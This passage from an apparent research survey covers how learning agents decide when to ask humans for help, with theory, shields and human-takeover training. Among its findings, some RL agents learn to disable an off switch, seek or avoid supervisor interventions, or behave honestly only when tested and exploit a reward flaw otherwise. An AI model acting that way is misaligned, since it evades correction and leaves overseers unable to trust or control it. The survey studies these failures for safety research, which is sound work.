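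The expert in these experiments was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, not a person, and it took over at once whenever the agent asked. During the opening phase, it also intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. AIM therefore learned to predict differences between actions, which Hoque and colleagues had criticised as a poor measure of risk. Human supervisors use other cues. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants stepped in after the robot's progress stalled. AIM could learn from such interventions too, but nobody has yet shown that it would then ask for help at the right moments.

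### Asking only when help is useful

A robot can detect stalled progress directly. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), a model that processes images and language estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot hands over control when this estimate does not rise over a longer period or drops suddenly, for example because the robot has let go of an object. This matches how people supervised the robot arm, and it has the same weakness in driving, where a car can progress steadily until it crashes.

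All the rules so far assume that the helper can improve the situation. This is often false. In the robot-arm recordings, the person's action was no better than the robot's in about 30% to 48% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some methods therefore compare the learned success rates of the agent and the human before deferring. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) contrasts this with novelty, which marks situations where the agent has no learned model. Comparing success rates is of little use there, because the agent has no relevant record of its own.

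Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to weigh the progress it would make alone against the progress it would make with help. The robot explores unknown terrain and can ask a remote operator to place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. A neural network predicts both amounts of progress from the last 100 time steps. These predictions shape what the network learns about the situation, and the robot then uses a policy trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to ask. The training data came from 134 simulated missions.

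The robot earns +1 for each step in which it explores new ground and −1 otherwise. If it asks, and the operator's help leads to progress, it earns

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−ΔA))

where ΔA is the increase in explored area. The fraction is at least 5 for any progress, so useful help earns between 6 and 11 points. Help that leads nowhere costs 1 point, and so does an unanswered request if the robot then makes progress by itself.

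The robot gets this reward even if it would have made the same progress alone. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

They then had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking its object detections. Each person completed three 10-minute missions, one without requests for help, one with a fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

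| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by participants | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy achieved more than the fixed rule with fewer requests, and it was tested with real people who could ignore them. Participants did not trust the robot more under the learned policy or rate its individual requests as more useful, possibly because the fixed rule responded to signs they could see, such as the robot standing still. Most participants were novices, and the study covered one kind of task in one place.

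A stuck robot can wait for an answer, and its reward is based on explored area, not safety. In a car, help is useful only if it arrives in time. A car travelling at 20 m/s reaches a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead in 3 seconds, so a helper who needs 5 seconds cannot prevent the crash. A policy that asks only when help is useful would correctly not ask, and the car would then depend on automatic braking.

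## What can be proved about agents that ask

Most rules for when an agent should ask for help are based on experiments, which cover only the situations the researchers tried. A few theoretical papers prove more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent that asks at the right moments becomes almost as safe as its helper and needs the helper less and less. These papers call the helper a mentor.

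Proofs about learning usually concern regret, the agent's shortfall in total reward relative to a reference policy. An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step goes to 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. An agent that makes √T mistakes meets this standard because its mistake rate keeps falling. In a million steps, it makes 1,000 mistakes. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of a fatal crash, the chance of surviving all 1,000 is 0.004%.

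Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In reinforcement learning, the usual proofs assume either that the agent can recover from any action or that someone resets it after each attempt. The agent can then try everything and keep what works, but neither assumption holds when a car hits a pedestrian.

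### Small risks multiply

In their model, the agent sees a situation x at each step and either chooses an action a or asks the mentor, who chooses one. μ(x, a) is the chance that this step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T steps is the product

μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T).

The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account.

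If every factor is 0.999, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A car making ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. If every factor is 0.99999, the chance is 99% for 1,000 steps but 70% for an hour of driving.

Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal. The difference between the mentor's total chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's must go to 0 as T grows, and so must the share of steps in which the agent asks. The designer chooses T in advance and makes the agent more cautious for longer runs. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes μ, since we can see only whether a crash happened, not how likely it was.

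An answer about one situation is useful elsewhere only if similar situations allow the same action. The paper calls this assumption local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

For example, if L is 0.001 per metre, using an answer from a situation 3 m away adds at most 0.003 to the risk.

### When an agent cannot ask rarely

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking for help goes to 0, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

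The proof divides a range of situations, numbered from 0 to 1, into sections. A coin toss in each section decides which of two actions is right, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Local generalization limits the loss from taking the wrong action, which is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle. Narrower sections reduce the loss from each mistake, but the agent needs more answers to cover them all.

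Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L is 1, so each wrong action adds an average of 0.0025 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 0.001%, even if it knows L and every future situation in advance.

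The positive result avoids this problem by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The usual measure is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the gap is below some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give either answer for a single gap, but no threshold makes the car brake at the larger of two gaps and not at the smaller. The coin tosses allow every combination of answers over any number of sections, so the VC dimension there is infinite.

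The theorem requires the agent to know a class with finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy. It also requires situations to vary randomly enough that they never concentrate on a tiny region. Otherwise, an opponent could keep choosing gaps right where the agent is unsure of the threshold. The proof doesn't need the second condition if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows for such an opponent. However, even the simple threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

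### How the algorithm works

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for learning which of many policies is best, with a rule for asking in unfamiliar situations:

1. Before the start, the program replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies and gives each the same weight.
2. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor. The program lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have chosen a different action.
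3. At the other steps, the program draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and this policy proposes an action.
4. The program finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If it is too far away, the agent asks, carries out the mentor's answer and stores it. Otherwise, it carries out the proposal.

For the car, suppose the speed is always 20 m/s, the only actions are coasting and braking, and the distance limit is 3 m. The mentor starts braking 50 m from a stopped vehicle. So far, the program has stored two answers, coasting at 60 m and braking at 45 m. The policy proposes coasting in each of these new situations:

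| Gap | Nearest stored coasting answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 58 m | 2 m away | The car coasts |
| 52 m | 8 m away | The agent asks, and the mentor coasts |
| 44 m | 8 m away | The agent asks, and the mentor brakes |
| 49.5 m | 2.5 m away | The car coasts, though the mentor would have braked |

At 44 m, the agent has a stored answer only 1 m away, but that answer was to brake, so it does not support coasting. At 49.5 m, the agent makes a mistake, which does little harm because the car can still stop from there, and at the next few decisions the gap will be more than 3 m from any stored answer to coast.

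The proof is divided in the same way. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance limit bounds how much risk each one can add. Multiplying these two bounds gives a bound on the total added risk. The number of requests is also bounded. An answer that confirms the proposal covers the surrounding area for that action, and only a limited number of such areas fit in a bounded space. Answers that contradict the proposal don't cover the area, but there can't be more of them than Hedge makes mistakes.

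If a single number between 0 and 1 describes the situation, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Steps | Distance limit | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 100,000 (10%) |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 32 million (3%) |

The agent makes more mistakes over the longer run, but the harm from each one falls faster than their number grows. These figures show only the trend, because they leave out the logarithm of T, which alone would raise the 1% to 14%, and the constants, which are unknown.

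The number of requests also depends heavily on how many numbers describe a situation. With n numbers, it grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) over T steps. At that rate, over a million steps, an agent would ask for help in 72% of steps with ten numbers and in 99% with the 240 distance readings of the MetaDrive agents.

### When the agent must also get somewhere

An agent can avoid catastrophe by copying a safe mentor, but the 2024 theorem does not cover how much reward the agent earns. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

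They illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Some earlier guarantees compared the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent actually reached. An agent stuck in the bad state then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there. The new paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows their own path, so a car that crashes in the first minute is compared with a mentor who is still driving an hour later.

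The algorithm is almost the same, but the assumption about similar situations now applies to the probabilities of the next state. Each borrowed answer can shift these probabilities only slightly. If R bounds the total of these shifts over the run's T steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the agent's shortfall is at most (T + 1) × R. For example, if R is 1% and T is 1,000, the shortfall is at most about 10 points out of a possible 1,000. As T grows, R goes to 0, and so does the average shortfall per step.

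According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. Two earlier results from 2019, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, covered only finite numbers of states, and their bounds grow in proportion to that number. The new bound on requests is also lower than the one from 2024. When ten numbers describe each state, it is 53% of a million steps instead of 72%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they suggest starting with recorded data so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole space by answering requests.

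### Assuming the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity. The agent starts with a large set of models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers experience. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

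Suppose the agent has three models, and β is 95%:

| Model | Probability | Value of accelerating | Value of coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 6% | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B together cover 96%, so the agent ignores C. In the worst case, accelerating is worth 0 and coasting is worth 0.7, so the car coasts. With β at 80%, the agent would consider only A and accelerate. With β at 97%, it would consider all three models. Both actions would then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent would ask the mentor.

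The agent also asks for help when the mentor might do much better. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It asks if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to 0. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as driving onto a frozen lake. For each such event, the set contains a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model before E happens, so its probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes it and therefore avoids causing E. The only risk is that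 misleading observations make the true model, and this copy with it, look too improbable. If w is the true model's initial probability, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

With w at 1% and c at 10%, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be 99.999%.

This works even if nobody describes the catastrophe in advance and the mentor would not recognise it, as long as the mentor avoids causing it. But the agent's models must include the true world, and the calculation is intractable for any rich set of models. The theorem on reward also gives no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

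*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* simplifies the design and adds rates. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −M possible. It hands over when its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and it also follows a mentor at random times to learn. If M is 199, a 1% probability of permanent disaster is enough to trigger a handover, because the value is then at most 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1. The paper proves that the agent is never the first to cause an event if M is large enough for that event.

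To be "large enough", M must double for every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. A 30-bit program, which is shorter than four characters of text, requires M to be at least a billion. The bound on safety handovers grows in proportion to M. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% initial probability for the true model, it comes to about 500 billion steps, or 1,600 years of driving. The actual number may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee that an agent protected against complicated catastrophes will become independent within a useful time.

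| Work | When the agent asks | What the proof promises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Far from stored answers, and at random | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Local generalization and a limited class of mentor policies |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Nearly the mentor's average reward, even if actions are irreversible | The same, applied to state changes |
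| Cohen and Hutter | Worst-case value is zero, or the mentor may do much better | Probably never first to cause a given event; at least the mentor's reward in the limit | The true world among the models |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | Predicted value is too low, and at random | Never first to cause a sufficiently simple event; a rate for matching the best mentor | The true world among the models, and a large M |

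The pessimistic agents can outperform their mentors because they also learn from rewards. If a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm ignores rewards and can only learn what the mentor would do.

### Testing the premises on the car

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues depend on four other premises:

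1. Similar situations call for similar actions.
2. The agent can tell which situations are similar.
3. The mentor is available and safe.
4. Nothing goes wrong while the agent waits for an answer.

The pessimistic agents replace the first two with the premise about their models, but they share the last two.

In the car, the first premise depends on when the mentor brakes. At 20 m/s, a car can coast for one more step and still stop in time if the gap is 35.4 m, but not if it is 35.2 m. If the mentor coasts until the last moment, copying an answer given at a gap only 20 cm larger can therefore be fatal, and no finite L is large enough for all such pairs of gaps. If the mentor starts braking at 50 m, every coasting answer is at least 14.7 m from the nearest gap where coasting would be fatal, and L can be as low as 0.07 per metre. So the guarantee works better with a mentor who leaves a wide margin.

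Plaut and colleagues discuss sudden jumps in risk using the example of X-rays. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots larger than 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm would not really be similar to one of 3 mm, and a good description of the situation would place them far apart. The agent does not have to know this description, only the distance to the nearest stored answer. They also show that without some such assumption, the guarantee is impossible even for simple classes of policies. This is a fair defence of the first premise, but it makes the second much harder to satisfy.

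Suppose the agent's description of a situation includes only the gap to the vehicle ahead and the car's own speed. While following another car at 20 m/s, the mentor has often coasted with a gap of 34 m. The agent then approaches a stopped vehicle at the same speed. When the gap reaches 34 m, the description is identical to one in which the mentor coasted. The distance between the two is zero, so the agent coasts without asking and can no longer stop in time. Adding the other vehicle's speed to the description would solve this, but someone has to know that it matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

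*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows that learned agents can ask for help too late. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right, and then moved the coin. The agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. When it was allowed to ask a better-trained agent for help whenever it was unsure of its action, it rarely asked on reaching the coin and asked mostly at the wall, after the mistake.

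Any help improved the score, but asking at random times worked better than asking when unsure, and about as well as using a detector of unusual images. To find out why, the researchers trained another program on the altered game to decide when to ask. Given the raw images, it asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. Given only the first agent's internal representation of the game, it asked less often with the coin in view than without it. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running to the right had always been enough. Trinh and colleagues did not test the algorithm from the theorems, and missing a coin is harmless. But a distance measured in that agent's internal representation would also have failed to register the coin.

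The pessimistic agents have some protection here, since their models can treat "the vehicle ahead is stationary" as a new event if the observations reveal it. But they treat harmless new events the same way, so an agent seeing its first green lorry might also treat it as the possible start of a catastrophe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* acknowledges that the agent may never do some beneficial things that no mentor has done.

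As for the third premise, all four guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor who drives with 99.9% safety per step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and an agent that matches this mentor perfectly is no safer. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists. The mentor must also be safe in whatever situation the agent hands over. An excellent driver who would never have followed a lorry at 10 m may not know how to get out of that position safely. Plaut and colleagues also note in their 2025 paper that a mentor may not always be available. They suggest that future agents might learn caution from less than catastrophic mishaps, as people do after food poisoning.

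The fourth premise, that the mentor answers within the same time step, holds in all these models but causes the most trouble in a moving car. A helper who needs 5 seconds would have to get the request at 133.3 m, where the situation may still be familiar to the agent, so the agent in the example above, which asks at 52 m, asks far too late.

Plaut and colleagues imagine a backup driver who is ready to take over. A driver who can answer at any moment has to watch the road the whole time, and so gets no rest even if the share of requests goes to 0. The agent could instead brake while it waits for an answer. Full braking from 52 m stops the car with 18.7 m to spare, which is safe unless someone is following too closely. However, the agent in these papers starts with no knowledge of its environment, so the designer would have to supply the rule that braking is safe.

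## What the learner learns from being corrected

When a shield, a supervisor or a helper replaces an agent's action, it also changes the data the agent learns from. In the car example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from a stopped vehicle, when the agent proposes to accelerate. The shield brakes fully instead, and the car stops 1.7 m short of the vehicle. The training program could credit this good outcome to either the action the agent proposed or the one the car carried out.

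### Credit for an action that never happened

Suppose the rest of the drive is worth 8 points if the car stops safely. Before any correction, the agent values accelerating at 9, because that has always gone well on an open road, and braking at 6. If the same correction happens many times, the estimates end up as follows:

| What the program updates | Accelerating | Braking | With the shield off |
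|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action only | 8 | 6 | Accelerates and crashes |
| Both actions, with the same credit | 8 | 8 | May do either |
| The executed action only | 9 | 8 | Accelerates and crashes |
| The executed action, plus a 5-point penalty for the proposal | 3 | 8 | Brakes and stops |

If the update credits the outcome to the action the agent proposed, rather than the shield's correction, the agent learns that accelerating toward a stopped vehicle ends in a safe stop. This is true while the shield is on. Without it, accelerating for a tenth of a second 35 m from the vehicle causes a crash at 3.5 m/s, even if the agent then brakes fully.

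If the learner credits only the executed action, nothing corrects its estimate of 9 for accelerating at 35 m, because the shield never lets the car accelerate there. This is a problem even though the method seems truer to what happened. Had the estimate started at 7, the agent would have learned to brake, but only by luck. A neural network may also carry over a high estimate from 37 m, where the shield allows acceleration and prevents the crash a moment later.

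With the penalty, the agent learns to brake without ever crashing. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss this option and the alternative of giving both actions the same credit, and conclude that the shield must stay on in either case. A penalised agent may still propose unsafe actions in states where the shield has rarely corrected it. It may also forget, as the Pong agents did. And since the penalty applies only where the shield would intervene, the agent can learn to drive up to that boundary, which leaves no room for error once the shield is off.

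If the shield stays on permanently, the penalty is unnecessary and may do harm. In the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' two grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalties. Agents that were penalized, or that proposed only one action per step, learned worse paths. Ranking also speeds up learning, because the agent can update up to four actions after one correction.

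### Driving at the road edge to get rescued

A human supervisor is supposed to leave eventually, so what the agent has learned from the corrections matters more. HACO trains a driving agent from human takeovers, without a reward. It favours the person's actions, and its values describe the agent and the person driving together. The agent can therefore reach high-value states by getting into danger and letting the person take over.

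Li and colleagues removed HACO's penalty for causing a takeover. The agent then learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, where the person had to take over every time. In the test drives nobody took over, so the agent left the road and never reached its destination.

| Cost of causing a takeover | Test success | Violations per test drive | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.07 | Drives toward the road edge |
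| Always 1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | Stays at the starting point |
| Graded, from 0 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | Drives to the destination |

The agent with the flat cost had the fewest violations of the three, but a low count means little when an agent does not do its task. This agent still had more than twice as many violations as the human driver, possibly because other vehicles ran into it.

Li and colleagues blame late takeovers for the flat cost's failure. If the agent has drifted to the right but is already steering back when the supervisor takes over, it still receives a flat cost of 1. If it is steering left by 0.3 and braking by 0.1, and the supervisor steers left by 0.5 and brakes by 0.3, the graded cost is only 0.02. If the agent were still steering right by 0.3 and accelerating by 0.1, the graded cost would be 1.98. The graded cost therefore lets the agent tell which of its actions the supervisor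 objected to, whereas the flat cost might follow almost anything the agent does while moving.

HACO penalizes the agent only for the first step of a takeover, so a long takeover brings no larger penalty than a short one caused by the same mistake. None of the reported runs tests this choice separately from the grading.

There was only one run with no penalty and one with a flat penalty. The difference between 0% and 83% success is too large to be a small random fluctuation, but another supervisor might have produced different failures. For example, a supervisor who also took over whenever the car stood still might have kept the agent with the flat penalty moving.

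### The start of an intervention as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the moment of takeover to train the agent and doesn't assume that the person then drives well. The paper argues that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the danger, but an agent that copies this learns to brake at the last moment. It would be better for the agent to learn to avoid the situation.

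Their method gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the data, including the steps when the supervisor was in control. Suppose the agent coasts toward the stopped vehicle and the supervisor brakes fully at 34 m. With a discount factor of 0.99, coasting twenty steps earlier, at 74 m, has a value of about −0.82. If the agent instead brakes at 3 m/s² from 74 m, it stops with 7.3 m to spare. Braking there has a value of 0 if the supervisor does not intervene, so the agent learns to brake earlier than the supervisor did.

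Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with experts of varying skill. Scores in the table are relative to a strong reference policy, which scores 100.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
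| One-legged hopping robot | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

HG-DAgger imitates the expert's corrections, so it performs worse when they are poor. RLIF's performance declines much less, and its agents trained with the weakest experts far outperformed those experts.

However, these experts were much better at judging actions than at performing the tasks. A separate value function scored the actions, and the expert intervened with a probability of about 95% if its action scored clearly higher than the agent's, and about 5% otherwise. When Luo and colleagues made this value function less accurate, the agents performed worse. Random interventions also worked much less well, especially for the pen. The hopping robot still did fairly well with them, though, so the timing of interventions cannot explain all of RLIF's success on that task.

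Their theorem makes the same distinction. The shortfall of RLIF's agent relative to the best policy is at most

min(judge's shortfall, expert's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

where δ is how much worse than the expert's action the agent's action may be before the expert intervenes, and ε is a measure of how often the learned policy differs from the judge's and the expert's. If the best policy earns 100, the judge's policy 95 and the expert 40, the first term is 5. The corresponding bound for DAgger depends only on the expert, and its first term is 60.

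A person also supervised a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. This shows that the timing of a person's interventions can give the learner enough information for such tasks, though a failed attempt at them only wastes time.

RLIF gives every intervention the same penalty, as did the version of HACO whose agent learned not to move. If a supervisor intervenes only to prevent collisions, a parked car gets a return of 0, the highest possible. The simulated judge avoids this problem because it also intervenes when an action makes too little progress. A driving supervisor would have to do the same consistently.

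### Avoiding the danger or avoiding the supervisor

An agent can reduce interventions by driving better or by going where nobody intervenes. Suppose a delivery car's short route is worth 10 points if nobody interrupts the trip and 4 if a supervisor does, which happens on half of these trips. A longer route without interruptions is worth 8.

A learner that counts interruptions values the short route at

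0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

and takes the long one. A learner that ignores them values the short route at 10 and takes it, although it then earns only 7 on average. The two would agree if the supervisor interrupted less than a third of the trips.

Whether the detour is good depends on why the supervisor interrupts. If the short route passes a school, avoiding it may be what the supervisor wants. But if the supervisor interrupts to carry out inspections, the agent has learned to avoid oversight. The four numbers are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell the difference from its rewards.

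Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, define a safely interruptible agent as one that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. The car that avoids inspections fails this definition because it learns to prevent interruptions, and the HACO agent at the road edge fails it because it learns to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that installing an off switch is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, describes Orseau and Armstrong's work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction.

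Orseau and Armstrong prove that a common algorithm, Q-learning, is already safely interruptible and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change. The difference lies in how they value the next state:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) → reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: Q(s, a) → reward + γ × (value of the next action actually executed)

On the short route, the car reaches a point where it can drive on, which is worth 10, or turn back, which is worth 4. The supervisor makes it turn back half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the route at 10 because it uses the better of the two options, while Sarsa uses the action the car actually takes and so values the route at 7 on average.

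### Which learning rules ignore corrections

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including shields and damaged motors. In its model, the agent knows the state when it chooses an action but not whether that choice will be overridden, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit. Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch before a supervisor uses it. In the other, it can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions are random.

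| Method | How it values what comes next | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action | Leaves it alone | Drinks it |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the action its own policy would choose | Leaves it alone | Drinks it |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action actually executed | Disables it | Avoids it |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of the whole policy | Disables it | Avoids it |

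No method did well in both worlds. An agent that ignores corrections also ignores damage to itself, because in both cases the executed action differs from the one it chose. A car that ignores a supervisor's takeovers could also ignore worn brakes.

A third experiment shows that an agent that does count corrections may learn to evade them. The agent can do a task for real or in a simulation. In both, it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation and stops the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. In all 100 training runs, the agent trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agents tried to exploit it in both, and the supervisor caught them. They earned less, but Langlois and Everitt call them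 arguably preferable because they reveal the flaw.

Indifference depends on three conditions that are easy to violate.

The program must record the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the learner treats the interruption as part of the environment. "Drive on" then leads to 10 points half the time and 4 points the other half, and even Q-learning values the short route at the average, 7. Designers can record the proposed action deliberately to make an agent avoid whisky, provided they can separate damage from supervision in the records.

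Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A strict shield violates this condition because it never lets the car accelerate at 35 m, so crediting only the executed action failed there, although in theory it teaches an agent to act as if no shield existed. The proofs cover only learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action.

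The third condition is that the reward must not depend on the corrections. HACO already values the next state by the action its own policy would choose, as Virtual Sarsa does, but its agent still sought takeovers because they determine which actions get high values. RLIF instead makes interventions the only thing to avoid. Switching to an indifferent learning rule would not help with either method.

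### What a charge does to an agent that should ask

An agent that can ask for help at no cost has a reason to ask all the time, like the HACO agent at the road edge. The obvious remedy is to charge for each request. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 points and a helper would certainly prevent it. The agent should then ask if

(estimated crash risk) × 1,000 > charge.

If the penalty for requesting help is 1 point, the agent asks when the risk exceeds 0.1%. If the penalty is 50 points, it carries on alone even at a risk of 4%, because the expected loss is only 40 points. A designer who raises the penalty to reduce the helper's workload therefore also makes the agent take more risks.

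The calculation also uses the agent's own estimate of the risk. If the agent underestimates risks by a factor of ten, a charge of 1 point makes it wait until the true risk is 1%. If it has never crashed, it may estimate the risk at zero and see no reason to ask for help. Experience doesn't correct the estimate, because a successful request produces a charge and an uneventful drive, while the crash the helper prevented never appears in the data. The agent can wrongly conclude that asking wastes points, and it may not discover the mistake until it crashes.

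It would be better to penalize only unnecessary requests, but HACO's graded cost would penalize the necessary ones instead. The cost is 2 when the agent would have accelerated and the helper brakes, even though the request was necessary, and 0 when both would have braked, even though it was unnecessary. A penalty for requests would have to shrink as the difference between the two actions grows. The agent could then avoid the penalty by proposing an absurd action every time it asks for help, unless the program evaluated the proposal separately.

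Lin and colleagues come closest to testing a penalty for using help. In their system, a program chooses between the robot's own policy and automated assistance. It receives a fixed penalty each time it uses assistance, and a further penalty that grows with the duration of whichever option it chose. It is not penalized when a person takes over.

The system needed periods in which the program may not use assistance. Otherwise, the program might keep choosing the reliable helper, and the robot's own policy would get too little practice to show that it had improved. These periods get longer after the robot has repeatedly followed a demonstrated path closely enough, and shorter after it strays too far or a safety system stops it. The published comparison tests whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalties for using assistance.

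In a car, a shield or an attentive supervisor would have to protect the agent during these periods.

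## Who should decide when the human steps in

A supervisor can catch dangers that the agent does not recognise, while a helper can do other work between requests. Suppose an agent drives for 1,000 hours and gets into 100 situations in which it would crash without help. If a supervisor watches the whole time and fails in one emergency out of 25, as estimated earlier, four crashes happen. If the agent instead asks for help in 90 of these situations and also makes five unnecessary requests an hour, the helper gets 5,090 requests. These take 85 hours at one minute each, and ten crashes happen. Letting the agent decide saves 915 hours of a person's time but leads to six more crashes.

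The comparison reverses if the supervisor's attention lapses. The operator in Tempe looked down 34% of the time the car was moving. If dangers are equally likely to begin at any moment, 34 of the 100 would begin while nobody was watching. The choice therefore depends on whether the agent misses more dangers than a real supervisor, who watches less closely as the agent gets better.

| | Supervisor decides | Agent decides |
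|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | Those the supervisor overlooks or sees too late | Those in which the agent is confident and wrong |
| Needless interruptions | Takeovers from an agent that would have coped | Requests in unfamiliar but harmless situations |
| Hours of watching | Every hour of driving | None between requests |
| Time to respond at 20 m/s | An average supervisor must start reacting 76.1 m from a stopped vehicle | A helper who needs 5 seconds must get the request 133.3 m away |

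### Ten thousand steps in MetaDrive

Cai and colleagues compared both kinds of design in experiments with real people, which they ran to test Predictive Preference Learning, their method of applying each correction to predicted states. Each method trained agents for 10,000 steps in the MetaDrive simulator, and the agents then drove alone in a separate test environment.

| Method | Who decides | Steps driven by the person | Test success |
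|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 3,800 | 36% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Supervisor | 4,900 | 46% |
| HACO | Supervisor | 6,300 | 11% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Supervisor | 2,900 | 76% |

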